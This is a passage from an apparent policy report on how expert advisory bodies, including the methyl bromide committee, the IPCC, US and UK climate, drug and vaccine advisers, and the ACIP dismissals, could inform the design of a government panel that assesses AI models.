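- **Recommended:** the use met the criteria.
- **Unable to recommend:** feasible alternatives were available.
- **Unable to evaluate:** the request did not contain enough information.
- **Noted:** the committee knew of alternatives, but the country said they would not work in its circumstances and the committee could not verify this.

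Governments struggled to decide how much methyl bromide to allow for the "noted" requests. They told the committee to sort all of these into "recommended", "not recommended" or "unable to assess", and gave the countries until the end of January 2004 to send more information. Two weeks later the committee had reviewed 47 requests. It recommended 44 in full or in part, rejected three small ones and placed none in "unable to assess". It recommended about 8,275 of the 10,514 tonnes requested.

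The committee still had some doubts after those two weeks. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, some requests still contained too little information for a full evaluation, and the committee had "to defer to the expertise and good faith efforts" of the country concerned. The panel regretted that its generosity might seem unfair to the countries and farmers who had worked hardest to give up the gas, and promised to be stricter. When governments abolished the category for unverified claims, the committee approved most of those claims.

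In the same round, the committee did mark other requests as impossible to assess: 93 tonnes for France and 150 for Portugal. Governments granted nothing for these requests when they met in March 2004. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005* lists 407 tonnes for France and 50 for Portugal, the amounts the panel had recommended. Portugal received no more, but France received another 67.6 tonnes later that year for melons, related crops and seeds, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2*. The decision does not specify whether any of this replaced the requests that the committee had been unable to assess.

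Governments then wrote the "unable to assess" category into the committee's procedure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* sets out the steps. Countries submit requests in January and can answer the committee's questions in March. The committee publishes its findings in May. If it could not assess a country's request, that country may discuss the request with the committee in July and send more information by early August. The committee looks at the request again later that month and reports in October, in time for the governments' annual meeting. If the information is still insufficient, the committee must mark the request "unable to assess" and explain clearly what was missing.

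The country bears the burden of proof throughout, but if the committee proposes a cut, it must cite evidence that an alternative works in similar circumstances. It must also explain any differences in how it treats similar requests, and each year it must ask governments to approve any standard assumptions it applies. These rules protect applicants from arbitrary decisions and give the committee a record to consult when a similar request arrives.

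In 2016, Canada requested 5.261 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat soil on Prince Edward Island, where growers produce young strawberry plants. The committee could not assess the request at first. Canada explained that chemical alternatives could not be used on the island because they might contaminate the groundwater, and that growing the plants without soil was too expensive in the final stages. Canada had also started new research. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (2016) then recommended the full amount, and governments granted it that October (Ozone Secretariat, *Critical-use exemptions*, 2016).

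Canada's exemption for 2025 was only 2.85 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting (Farms.com, *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*, 2025). The committee's "unable to assess" finding did not end the use in 2016, but because of it Canada had to explain which alternatives it had ruled out and why.

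### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports to its 195 member governments on the science and effects of climate change and possible ways to control it. Like the UN's AI panel, it assesses policies but does not prescribe them.

Governments agree on the outline of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report and nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects them. The authors, who are unpaid, assess published research and revise their drafts after comments from other experts and from governments. For the physical science volume published in August 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 studies and answered over 78,000 comments. They used the IPCC's scales of confidence and likelihood to show how uncertain their findings were.

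The full report runs to thousands of pages, so most officials rely on the Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates approve this summary line by line, usually at a meeting of a week or more, with the leading authors present. A sentence passes only if no government still objects. The authors can reject any wording that the chapters do not support, so delegates can make a sentence vaguer or remove it but should not be able to make it false. If governments cannot agree, the report can record their differing views.

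The main benefit of this procedure is that it makes governments more likely to accept the findings. An oil exporter that has agreed to a sentence about the cause of warming cannot easily dispute it in the next round of treaty talks. Officials who attend the meeting also learn what the authors meant and can explain it at home. But in December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, even though all four had taken part in approving its summary two months earlier.

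Approval also takes time. The IPCC's sixth round of reports began in 2015 and ended in March 2023, and the last approval meeting overran by about two days. Most of those years went to writing and review, but each approval meeting takes months to prepare, and the newest studies come out too late to be included.

Government approval can seriously affect a summary's wording when a finding suggests who is to blame. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Some delegates feared that negotiators would use the income groups to decide who had to cut emissions. The figures remained in the full report, where far fewer officials would see them. Governments might be similarly reluctant to approve a sentence naming the countries whose developers released the riskiest AI models.

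Line-by-line approval probably makes sense for a few broad findings about AI that governments will need for years, such as whether developers can reliably detect dangerous behaviour before release. It would be far too slow for a question about one model, and would give every government a chance to protect its own companies.

### What an AI panel could copy

| Body | Who asks | How it reviews evidence | What it writes | How it shows dissent and doubt | Must the government reply? |
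|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS | The law, for new reactors; the NRC, for other matters | Examines the design and the NRC staff's draft evaluation | Public letters with recommendations | Signed comments from members; doubt in ordinary words | NRC staff answer its recommendations; the commissioners settle disputes |
| CASAC | The law, every five years | Criticises the EPA staff's assessments in public | Letters on the science and the limits | Members' comments and separate ranges; five categories for cause | Yes, the EPA must explain important departures |
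| Climate Change Committee | The law, for each carbon budget and every year | Models scenarios and calls for evidence | Advice on budgets and progress reports | Scenarios; one agreed text | Yes, by 15 October for progress reports |
| Methyl bromide committee | A country that wants an exemption | Checks each request against fixed criteria | A recommended amount for each use | "Unable to assess", with the missing facts; minority views where members disagree | No, but governments decide on the exemptions together |
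| IPCC | Its member governments | Assesses published research, with several rounds of review | Assessments without policy advice | Scales of confidence and likelihood | No |

An AI panel could copy the reactor committee and review important models one at a time, concentrating on what has changed since the last version. Concentrating on changes is riskier for AI, because retraining a model may change its behaviour in ways that nobody has listed. Engineers can list the differences between the AP600 and AP1000 reactors and work out which calculations they affect. The panel would therefore have to repeat its main tests on each version, although it could reuse the protocol and skip versions that add no new abilities. It would also have to begin before release, as the reactor committee did when it discussed NuScale's design before the company applied. A review of 2.5 months is a small part of a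 seven-year licence, but some developers now release new models more often than every 2.5 months.

The reactor committee's closed sessions seem a better model for confidential evidence than the EU rule that lets only three panel members read a developer's documents. The whole panel could question the developer in private, then publish its conclusions without the details that would help a competitor or a criminal. This would increase the risk of leaks, so the government would have to vet the members and restrict their outside work. The reactor committee's members are part-time government employees who may work up to 130 days a year. An AI panel would probably need a schedule closer to that than to the few meetings a year of a typical vaccine committee.

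A duty to reply is a small burden and could combine the best parts of several systems. The Climate Change Act sets a fixed date for the government's reply, which goes to Parliament. The Clean Air Act requires reasons that a court can examine, and the NRC's staff answer the recommendations in each letter. For an alert about an AI model, the reply would have to be due within weeks, and the government might need to publish a short version first if a full answer would reveal how to misuse the model. The panel would also have to separate its findings from its policy views, as the ozone case suggests.

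"Unable to assess" would be the hardest feature to copy, because its usefulness depends on who loses when information is missing. A country that wants an exemption to use methyl bromide doesn't get one until it supplies the facts, so it has good reason to supply them. Under the EU's AI Act, a model normally stays on sale while the panel is uncertain. If the panel announced that it could not assess the model without its virus filter, the developer would lose nothing by withholding the information, and might prefer that finding to a thorough test. An "unable to assess" finding would work much better if the government first ruled that the filter must stay in place until the developer had supplied the missing tests.

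## Do governments follow the advice, and does it improve their decisions?

A standing advisory body is worth the time and money it takes only if the government acts on its advice and makes better decisions as a result. Researchers have counted how often governments follow vaccine committees, climate advisers and drug advisers, but have found it much harder to show that the advice improved decisions.

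### What governments report about their vaccine committees

Henaff and colleagues, all WHO staff, compared governments' answers to the WHO and UNICEF questionnaire for 2012 and 2023. Their abstract contrasts 77 per cent of groups meeting all six criteria in 2023 with 33 per cent in 2012, but the 33 per cent is a share of all reporting countries, including those without a group. The table shows the two denominators separately and uses a 2012 total of 63, the sum of the regional counts.

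| Measure | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a group | 61% (116 of 191) | 88% (170 of 193) |
| Countries whose group met all six criteria | 33% (63 of 191) | 68% (131 of 193) |
| Existing groups that met all six criteria | 54% (63 of 116) | 77% (131 of 170) |

The improvement is large on any of these measures, but the share of existing groups that met the standard rose by less than half. Africa improved most, from 3 countries to 36. The number in the Western Pacific fell from 7 to 6, largely because small island states made no progress. Among low-income countries, 85 per cent now meet all six criteria, compared with 69 per cent of rich ones. Henaff and colleagues credit outside support, including money from Gavi for secretariats and meetings.

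Since 2021 the questionnaire has also asked whether the group issued a recommendation during the year and whether the health ministry adopted one.

| In 2023 | Groups that met all six criteria (131) | Other groups (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Issued at least one recommendation | 94% | 64% |
| Had at least one adopted | 91% | 62% |
| Had at least one adopted, among groups that issued any | About 97% | About 97% |

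Ministries do not seem to prefer advice from groups that meet the criteria. Once a group had issued some advice, the ministry was equally likely to adopt at least part of it whether or not the group met the criteria (last row, calculated by division from the other two). The middle row is higher for groups that met the criteria because they were more likely to issue any advice at all.

Some of that difference comes from how the measure is defined. A group that holds no meeting during the year fails the criteria and has little chance to recommend anything. Of the 39 groups that failed the criteria, 17 reported no meeting in 2023. Yet about 25 of the 39 reported a recommendation, so at least three must have issued one without reporting a meeting. Those groups may have agreed their recommendations by email, or their forms may contain errors.

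A ministry that takes vaccination seriously probably both pays for its committee's staff and listens to its advice, so the ministry's attitude could explain why the committee meets the criteria and why its advice is adopted. Experts may also work harder for a minister who tends to follow their advice. Figures from a single year cannot separate these explanations from the one WHO favours, that better procedure leads to more adoption. Following the same countries for several years would help show whether adoption rose only after their committees began to meet the criteria.

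The answers are also the health ministries' own reports of their willingness to listen. A ministry that adopted one recommendation out of ten gives the same "yes" as one that adopted all ten. A "yes" doesn't show that the advice improved any decisions, because a ministry can adopt bad advice, or good advice that it was going to follow anyway.

### Did outside support make the committees work sooner?

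SIVAC was a programme that helped countries set up advisory groups until 2017. *Strengthening national vaccine decision-making* (van Zandvoort, Howard and colleagues, 2019) compared 77 countries over time, all poor enough to qualify for Gavi's support in 2008. SIVAC had helped 31 of them. The researchers called a group functional from the first year in which its government answered "yes" on all six criteria. They counted the years before SIVAC's help arrived as unsupported, so that results from those years were not attributed to the programme.

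Between 2010 and 2016, 22 of the 31 supported countries (71 per cent) and 20 of the other 46 (43 per cent) reported a functional group. Those that succeeded took an average of 2.0 years with support and 2.8 years without. After adjusting for national income, health spending and how many criteria each group met at the start, the researchers estimated that supported countries reached the standard at 2.65 times the rate of the others (plausible range 1.16 to 6.05).

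The estimate is fragile. When the researchers looked only at the 52 countries that reported having a group in 2016, the ratio fell to 1.77, with a range of 0.73 to 4.27, which includes no effect. This doesn't refute the main result, because chance is harder to rule out in a smaller sample. A more serious problem is that van Zandvoort and colleagues had to count blank answers as "no". In 2016, unsupported countries left 49 per cent of the answers blank and supported countries only 10 per cent, so part of SIVAC's apparent success may only reflect more complete forms. Many countries had also asked for SIVAC's help and might have done well without it.

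SIVAC probably shortened the time it took countries to have a committee that met the criteria. The study measured only that time and did not look at the countries' vaccine decisions.

### Six committees at close range

*The role of National Immunisation Technical Advisory Groups (NITAGs)* gives a better idea of what committees do with their influence. In 2017, the researchers interviewed 56 committee members, officials and outside partners in Armenia, Ghana, Indonesia, Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda. They also read committee documents and observed a meeting in every country except Ghana, which was still trying to set up its group after four years and had had three health ministers since 2015.

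The ministries in Armenia and Indonesia had adopted all their committees' recent recommendations, four or five in each country. Those in Senegal and Uganda had adopted some of three recommendations, and Nigeria's committee had only just issued its first. However, some recommendations came after the ministry had already decided what to do, for instance to apply for Gavi funding. These count as adopted even though the committee didn't change the decision.

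In other cases the committee did make a difference. WHO advised giving newborns a hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours, but most births in Senegal took place at home, so the Senegalese committee extended the limit to 72 hours. One interviewee recalled that before the committee existed, a single advocate had spent years pressing for this vaccine and had lobbied the first lady. Another said the committee had resisted pressure from WHO to introduce a meningitis vaccine straight away, because the vaccine did not match the strains in the country.

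Unlike the questionnaire, these accounts can explain how a committee changes a decision. But they come mostly from people involved in the system, who have reasons to think well of it. The researchers also did not examine whether disease rates changed afterwards.

### The secretariat bottleneck

The number of questions a committee can answer depends on how many reviews its secretariat can prepare. Henaff and colleagues' table gives little support for their claim that a shortage of staff explains the low score on sending out papers a week early. The number of groups that sent papers a week early, 153, equals the number that held a meeting, and the two counts match in every region and income group. It seems that every group that held a meeting sent its papers on time, and that the others failed the criterion only because they had no meeting.

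The six-country study has better evidence of a bottleneck. Several secretariats relied on part-time staff on loan from the immunisation programme, who sometimes lacked the skills to review studies. Senegal's committee postponed a review of the whole vaccination programme partly because its secretariat was too busy. Nigeria's committee had no money to meet in 2016. Henaff and colleagues want the questionnaire to ask about dedicated staff, but nobody has defined an adequate secretariat.

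A government that wants faster advice on AI should therefore probably hire analysts before it appoints more experts. A body of ten members with enough staff may produce more than a body of sixty with only two people to prepare its papers.

### British ministers and their climate advisers

British ministers have to reply to the Climate Change Committee's annual progress reports, so researchers can count how often they accept its advice. In *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) classified the government's replies to 592 of the 700 recommendations the committee made between 2009 and 2020. Ministers accepted 23 per cent. According to CAST's briefing on the same research, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), they rejected nearly half and gave a non-committal answer to most of the rest.

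Full acceptance was rare. According to CAST, it made up 2 per cent of the accepted cases, or about three recommendations, but other summaries of the study could mean 2 per cent of all replies, or about 12.

Ministers were over four times as likely to accept a recommendation on cutting emissions if it covered several sectors rather than one, and less likely if it had a target or deadline. They were nearly five times as likely to accept a recommendation on adapting to climate change if the committee had made it before. Repetition may have persuaded them, or circumstances may have changed in the meantime. Dudley and colleagues advise committees to keep recommendations short, clear and direct, and to repeat them. A committee could also raise its acceptance rate by leaving out targets, but ministers would then be agreeing to less.

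The wording of advice may not matter very much. Dudley's earlier thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (2023), combined the written replies with 36 interviews. She concluded that the government's political priorities, existing policy and support from affected groups mattered more than how the committee worded its advice. The committee had more direct influence during or after extreme weather, and at other times its ideas spread slowly through government.

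Ministers have followed the committee much more closely on the carbon budgets. Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040* that in June 2026 the government chose an 87 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2040, in line with the committee's advice. Holder's *'A decisive moment'* reports that Members of Parliament approved it despite Conservative and Reform opposition. There have been exceptions. Parliament asked for an extra review before it accepted the budget for 2023 to 2027, and in 2016 it ignored advice to include international shipping, according to CCCEP's *How influential is the UK’s Committee on Climate Change?*

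An emissions cap that applies in 12 years carries little political risk for today's ministers, but the measures needed to meet it affect voters now. Carbon Brief reports that in 2026 the committee found progress "too slow", with emissions from transport and electricity rising in the previous year. Ministers might similarly accept an AI panel's general principles but reject a specific test that would delay a release.

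The committee's analysis is also widely used outside the ministries. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021) collected every mention of the committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. It found that all the major parties used the committee's analysis, and concluded that the committee's influence had grown. Politicians sometimes quote experts to support what they already believe, so mentions are weaker evidence of influence than a changed vote. But it is useful for opposing parties to argue from the same figures.

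### Votes at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, can ask committees of outside experts for an advisory vote on a drug. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that by November 2022 the agency had followed 262 of 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 (88 per cent). *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* gives a similar figure, 75 out of 88 (85 per cent).

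The agency was more likely to follow a "yes" than a "no". It approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that advisers supported (97 per cent), but also 20 of the 60 they opposed. It may not have overruled them in all 20 cases, because the typical approval after a negative vote took nearly two years, long enough for new evidence to arrive, though the agency rarely asked the advisers to review it. In three cases advisers voted to wait for trial results. The agency waited once, for a new use of a cancer drug, and approved the other two drugs without the results.

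Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may correctly guess what it was going to do, or the agency may organise the committee to get the answer it wants. Each would produce the same rate. The rate also excludes questions the agency never asked. Its committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021.

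The acceptance rates of the drug advisers (88 per cent) and the climate advisers (23 per cent) are a poor guide to their relative influence. The FDA picks the questions its advisers answer and has to decide them anyway, whereas the Climate Change Committee picks its own subjects and often asks ministers to do something they had not planned. A government should therefore be wary of judging an AI panel by its acceptance rate, because a panel can easily raise that rate by recommending what the minister has already decided.

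### What would show that decisions improve?

To find out whether a committee's advice improves decisions, researchers would have to compare the results of decisions made with it and similar decisions made without it. In the vaccine field, Sume and colleagues came closest. They counted the changes that 22 countries and territories in the Eastern Mediterranean made to their vaccination programmes from 2010 to 2021. In 2021, 83 per cent of the high-income countries had an advisory group that met all six criteria, compared with 20 per cent of the low-income ones. Yet the high-income countries had made about nine changes each over the period, and the low-income ones about seven.

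This result suggests that the criteria may not drive policy, but it has other possible explanations. Gavi paid for many new vaccines in poor countries, and nearly every country followed global instructions on polio and COVID-19. The number of changes is also a poor measure of a committee's quality, since a good committee will sometimes advise against a vaccine. Sume and colleagues had no record of what the committees had recommended, and concluded that the committees' contribution needs more documentation.

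A programme like SIVAC could provide a stronger test. It cannot help every country at once, so it could choose at random which ones go first. Researchers could then compare the early and late groups on deaths prevented per dollar spent on vaccines, and on how often countries had to reverse a decision. This would take many years and many countries, because a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance.

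The drug votes would allow an easier, partial test. If the drugs that the FDA approved after its advisers voted against them later caused more harm, or failed more follow-up trials, than those the advisers supported, the advisers probably noticed something the agency missed. Daval and colleagues did not examine this.

No study seems to have shown that a standing advisory body improves outcomes. The environmental research organisation WRI (2022) compared nine climate advisory bodies in six countries, but relied on interviews about their perceived impact. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* notes that researchers have not yet established how far the British government carries out even the recommendations it accepts. Hardly anyone has run a comparison that could show an effect, so the lack of proof is not evidence that the bodies are useless.

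An AI panel would handle too few questions at first for a randomised trial, but it could start collecting evidence with its first case. Before opening the panel's brief on the virus filter, the responsible official would write down a provisional decision and the reasons for it. A few years later, reviewers who did not know which decision came first could judge the provisional and final decisions against what had happened since. If the two decisions were the same in 20 or 30 cases, the panel would mostly be confirming what officials would have decided anyway.

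## What keeps such a body independent of government and industry?

An advisory body can lose its independence to the government that appoints it or to the industry it advises on. Protecting it from industry can expose it to government, because a minister can cite members' ties to industry as the reason for dismissing them, whatever the real motive. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, gave that reason when he dismissed all the members of ACIP, the federal vaccine advisory committee, in 2025.

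### How the American vaccine committee lost its members

Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before he took office. In May 2025 he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines to pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting ACIP. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026) reports that on 9 June he dismissed all 17 ACIP members, citing their financial ties to drug companies. tdefender is an outlet of Children's Health Defense, the campaign group Kennedy once chaired. His department presented the dismissals as a way to restore public trust in vaccines.

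Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. A court order attached to Woodward and Zorn's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), a government filing, describes how the department used to choose members. Officials advertised widely and collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed the applicants, a process that took about two years. The judge estimated that Kennedy's process had taken less than four months, even on the most generous view. Kennedy also removed medical societies' representatives from ACIP's working groups, calling the societies special interest groups.

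The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccination from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making", and in December it did the same, by 8 votes to 3, for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative. CDC adopted all three changes. HHS's *Request for Information* (2026) explains that doctors should normally vaccinate under a routine recommendation, but under shared decision-making "there is no default".

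On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, CDC's acting director, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other developed countries, and O'Neill relied on the heads of three other agencies and on talks with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. He did not consult ACIP, although Kennedy had by then chosen all its members.

### The "fair balance" case

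The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which had sued in July 2025, later challenged the new committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs panels that advise the executive branch. The Act requires panels to have a written charter and, in most cases, to meet in public. Their membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the panel's task. Panels must also have safeguards against improper influence from special interests or the official who appoints the members.

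Judge Brian Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026 that the groups would probably win. He found that six of ACIP's 15 members at the time appeared to have no expertise in vaccines and that three others had too little. They included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but ACIP's charter calls for knowledge of vaccines or immunisation. He treated the hasty selection as further evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to balance.

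Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, the three votes and the January schedule. He held that CDC could not bypass ACIP, because Congress had named the committee in several laws on who pays for vaccines. He did not suspend the May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that CDC's later changes might already have replaced it. The ruling was preliminary, pending the full case.

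The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. Its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn, argue that an appointment harms nobody, since a recommendation has no legal effect until the CDC director adopts it. They also object that judges would end up checking the credentials of advisers across the government. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management and one of the suspended members, told The Defender that he did not see how a judge was qualified to assess the members' expertise.

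The lawyers also complain that Murphy suspended more people than he needed to. He had found fault with the qualifications of nine members, so at least four of the 13 lost their seats because the selection process had "tainted" the whole committee. The government would have accepted suspending only enough members to restore the balance.

The medical groups reply that the suspension protects public health, and they defended the ruling against the charge of overreach in a brief, as *Medical Groups Urge 1st Circ. To Back Vaccine Panel Freeze* (Muyskens, 2026) reported in July. They also rejected the government's claim of urgency, saying the health department had itself stalled the case for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

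At the hearing on 6 October, some of the three appeal judges seemed to share the government's doubts about the remedy. David Barron, the chief judge, said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, according to the Cyprus Mail. The government's case seems strongest on this point, but it is much weaker on whether courts may review vaccine policy at all. Its lawyers had told Murphy that no court could review even a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles.

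The court's public docket showed no decision by 10 November (thevaccinecourt, 2026, *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?*). Meanwhile, in a notice of 30 October, the government had invited nominations for new members until the end of December, without specifying whether they would replace the whole panel (Demasi, 2026, *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*). The government had told the appeal judges that any new committee would end up back in court. That is possible, but Kennedy could have started the normal procedure in March.

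The Act let the medical groups challenge unqualified replacements, but it did not bring back the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed, so the committee had too few members to vote.

### The cost of a committee that cannot meet

ACIP did not meet in the first eleven months of 2026. CDC cancelled the meetings planned for March, June and October and set the next one for late February 2027. Older recommendations remain in force, so most people can still get their usual vaccines free. The problem is with new products, which have no older recommendation to rely on.

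The US drug regulator approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026. Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma, paid $40 for it because his insurer would not cover a vaccine without an ACIP recommendation, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *No new vaccine recommendations issued in the US*. Most private insurers must cover what ACIP recommends, but only after a delay. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) explains that a recommendation in December 2026 could make cover compulsory from January 2028, but one in January 2027 might not until January 2029. With no meeting before February, patients will probably have to wait for the later date.

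Insurers can choose to pay sooner. A manager at a Colorado pharmacy chain said that most major plans already covered the vaccine in full, according to Denver7's *New mRNA flu vaccine available at select pharmacies in Colorado* (2026), so Kroening's bill may be unusual. People in some states may also have to find a doctor who stocks the new vaccine, because pharmacists there can give only the vaccines that ACIP has recommended.

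Medicare covers the vaccine for older people anyway, because Congress wrote flu vaccines directly into the law (Money Talks News, *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, 2026). Oddly, this means people aged 65 and over get the vaccine free on weaker evidence, while some people aged 50 to 64 have to pay. For the younger group, the regulator relied on a trial that counted cases of flu. For the older group, it relied mainly on immune responses and may require another trial.

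A working committee could have dealt with this difference, perhaps by recommending the vaccine for the younger group and abstaining on the older one. Unlike an I statement, which follows a review, the silence of a committee that cannot meet gives no information about the vaccine. New evidence cannot end this silence, because it depends on a court and a minister. Yet the insurer and the pharmacist must treat it like an abstention, because under the law only the existence of a recommendation matters.

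The regulator's advisers chose the virus variant for the 2026–27 COVID-19 vaccines in May, but ACIP's advice, the usual next step, was missing, as McCrear and Goad (2026) point out in *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?*. Leading medical groups tried to fill the gap in September with joint guidance on flu and COVID-19 vaccines, hoping to reduce the confusion, according to PBS News' *Top U.S. doctors offer updated flu and COVID vaccine recommendations* (2026). Doctors can follow this guidance, but it does not trigger the federal duty to pay. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* describes an executive order in which the President recommended fewer vaccines for most children.

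A law that depends on a panel's advice should therefore provide for the panel's absence. It could name a substitute body, or temporarily extend cover to any product the regulator approves. This is less of a problem for the EU's AI rules, because the AI Office can investigate a model without an alert from the scientific panel. If a future law let a developer remove the virus filter only with a panel's approval, a minister could keep the filter in place indefinitely by leaving seats empty. If the law required the filter only when a panel recommended it, empty seats would let the developer operate without it.

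### When advice has the force of law

Giving a panel's advice legal force makes it harder for officials to ignore, but can also give them more control over the panel. Braidwood Management, a Texas company with a Christian owner, objected to paying for insurance that covered drugs to prevent HIV. Its insurer had to cover them because the US Preventive Services Task Force had given them an A grade. The company argued that the task force's members had so much power over insurers that they were officers of the United States, and that nobody had appointed them as the Constitution requires.

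In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* that the appointments of Task Force members were valid. The majority reasoned that the members answer to the health secretary, who can dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. The law that set up the Task Force describes its members as independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure, but the majority did not think this wording protected them from dismissal.

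Patients kept their free screening and drugs, and Kennedy gained a clear legal basis for controlling the Task Force. The following month he postponed one of its meetings. After the press reported that he planned to remove all the Task Force's members, the American Medical Association urged him to keep them.

The ruling also affected the ACIP case. Murphy asked both sides whether it meant that ACIP was no longer an advisory committee under the 1972 Act. The medical groups said no, because ACIP's advice has no effect until CDC adopts it. The government used the same point to argue that the committee's membership could not have harmed the groups. If an American AI panel's findings bound developers directly, the Constitution would probably require that a politician be able to overrule the panel. If the findings were only advice, the panel might be freer, but a court might see less reason to protect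 it. Requiring the government to publish its reasons for rejecting advice seems a better compromise than giving that advice automatic legal force.

### Other dismissals

The EPA has replaced its outside advisers under both parties. In 2017 its head, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its committees, arguing that the money compromised their independence. He did not bar scientists with industry funding. A federal court struck the rule down in 2020. The next year a new head, Michael Regan, dismissed more than 40 members of the clean air committee and the agency's Science Advisory Board, saying he wanted to restore scientific integrity. He invited them to reapply. Two of the former advisers sued because the new clean air committee had nobody from industry, but a judge refused to suspend its work.

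In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed the members of both bodies again. It said it was reversing the politicisation of the committees under the previous administration. Regan had some justification for the earlier dismissals, since Pruitt's rule had kept out many of the best-qualified academics. But they made it easier for his successors to treat the seats as political appointments. He could have let the members' terms run out and chosen their replacements by an open procedure, though he would have had to work with Pruitt's choices in the meantime.

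In Britain's best-known case, which involved no allegation about money, home secretary Alan Johnson dismissed David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In a lecture published in October 2009, Nutt had argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and had criticised ministers for putting cannabis in a stricter legal class against the council's advice. Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other council members resigned within two weeks.

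Johnson's concern was reasonable, because a minister may find it hard to trust an adviser who publicly attacks the final decision. But Nutt was describing evidence in his own field, and scientists may refuse to serve if they expect to lose their posts for that. In 2010 the government published principles that protect advisers' academic freedom and their right to speak about their work, while asking them to respect ministers' right to decide.

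The resignations also created a legal problem. Ministers had to consult the council before they banned a drug, and the law required the council to include people from particular professions. When the veterinary member left in 2010, it became doubtful whether the council could lawfully advise on mephedrone, a new stimulant. Parliament later removed the list of professions, which made resignations less likely to stop the council's work but made it easier for a minister to appoint unsuitable members.

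Overlapping terms did not protect the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), because Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could end them all on the same day. It would help more to let ministers dismiss a member only for misconduct or long absence, with published reasons, and to require outgoing members to stay until qualified successors are ready. A determined legislature could still override both rules, and in the United States the limit on dismissals might not be allowed for a panel whose advice is binding.

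### Do conflict-of-interest rules change votes?

Kennedy cited conflicts of interest as his reason for the dismissals. In 2025, however, the health economist Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of ACIP members who declared a conflict had fallen from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Personal payments from vaccine makers had become rare. These figures depend on members disclosing their conflicts fully, and in 2009 the health department's inspector general found omissions in 97 per cent of the forms he reviewed from CDC's advisers. Checking the forms would have been a better response to that finding than dismissing every member 16 years later.

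Panels have three main ways to deal with ties to industry.

| Rule | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Members declare their ties and take part | The UN's AI panel | Readers may not know how far to discount the advice |
| Recusal | Members sit out decisions that affect their interests | Most vaccine committees | The panel may lose its best-informed members for that decision |
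| Exclusion | People with certain ties cannot join | The EU's AI panel | The panel loses them for every decision |

Disclosing conflicts of interest can backfire if it is the only safeguard. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

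The best evidence on real votes comes from the committees that advise the US drug regulator. Kanter (publishing as Pham-Kanter in 2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 advisers from 1997 to 2011. Advisers with no financial ties voted for the company's drug about 52 per cent of the time. The figure was 63 per cent for those with ties only to that company, and 84 per cent for those who had sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so these differences do not prove that money changed anyone's mind.

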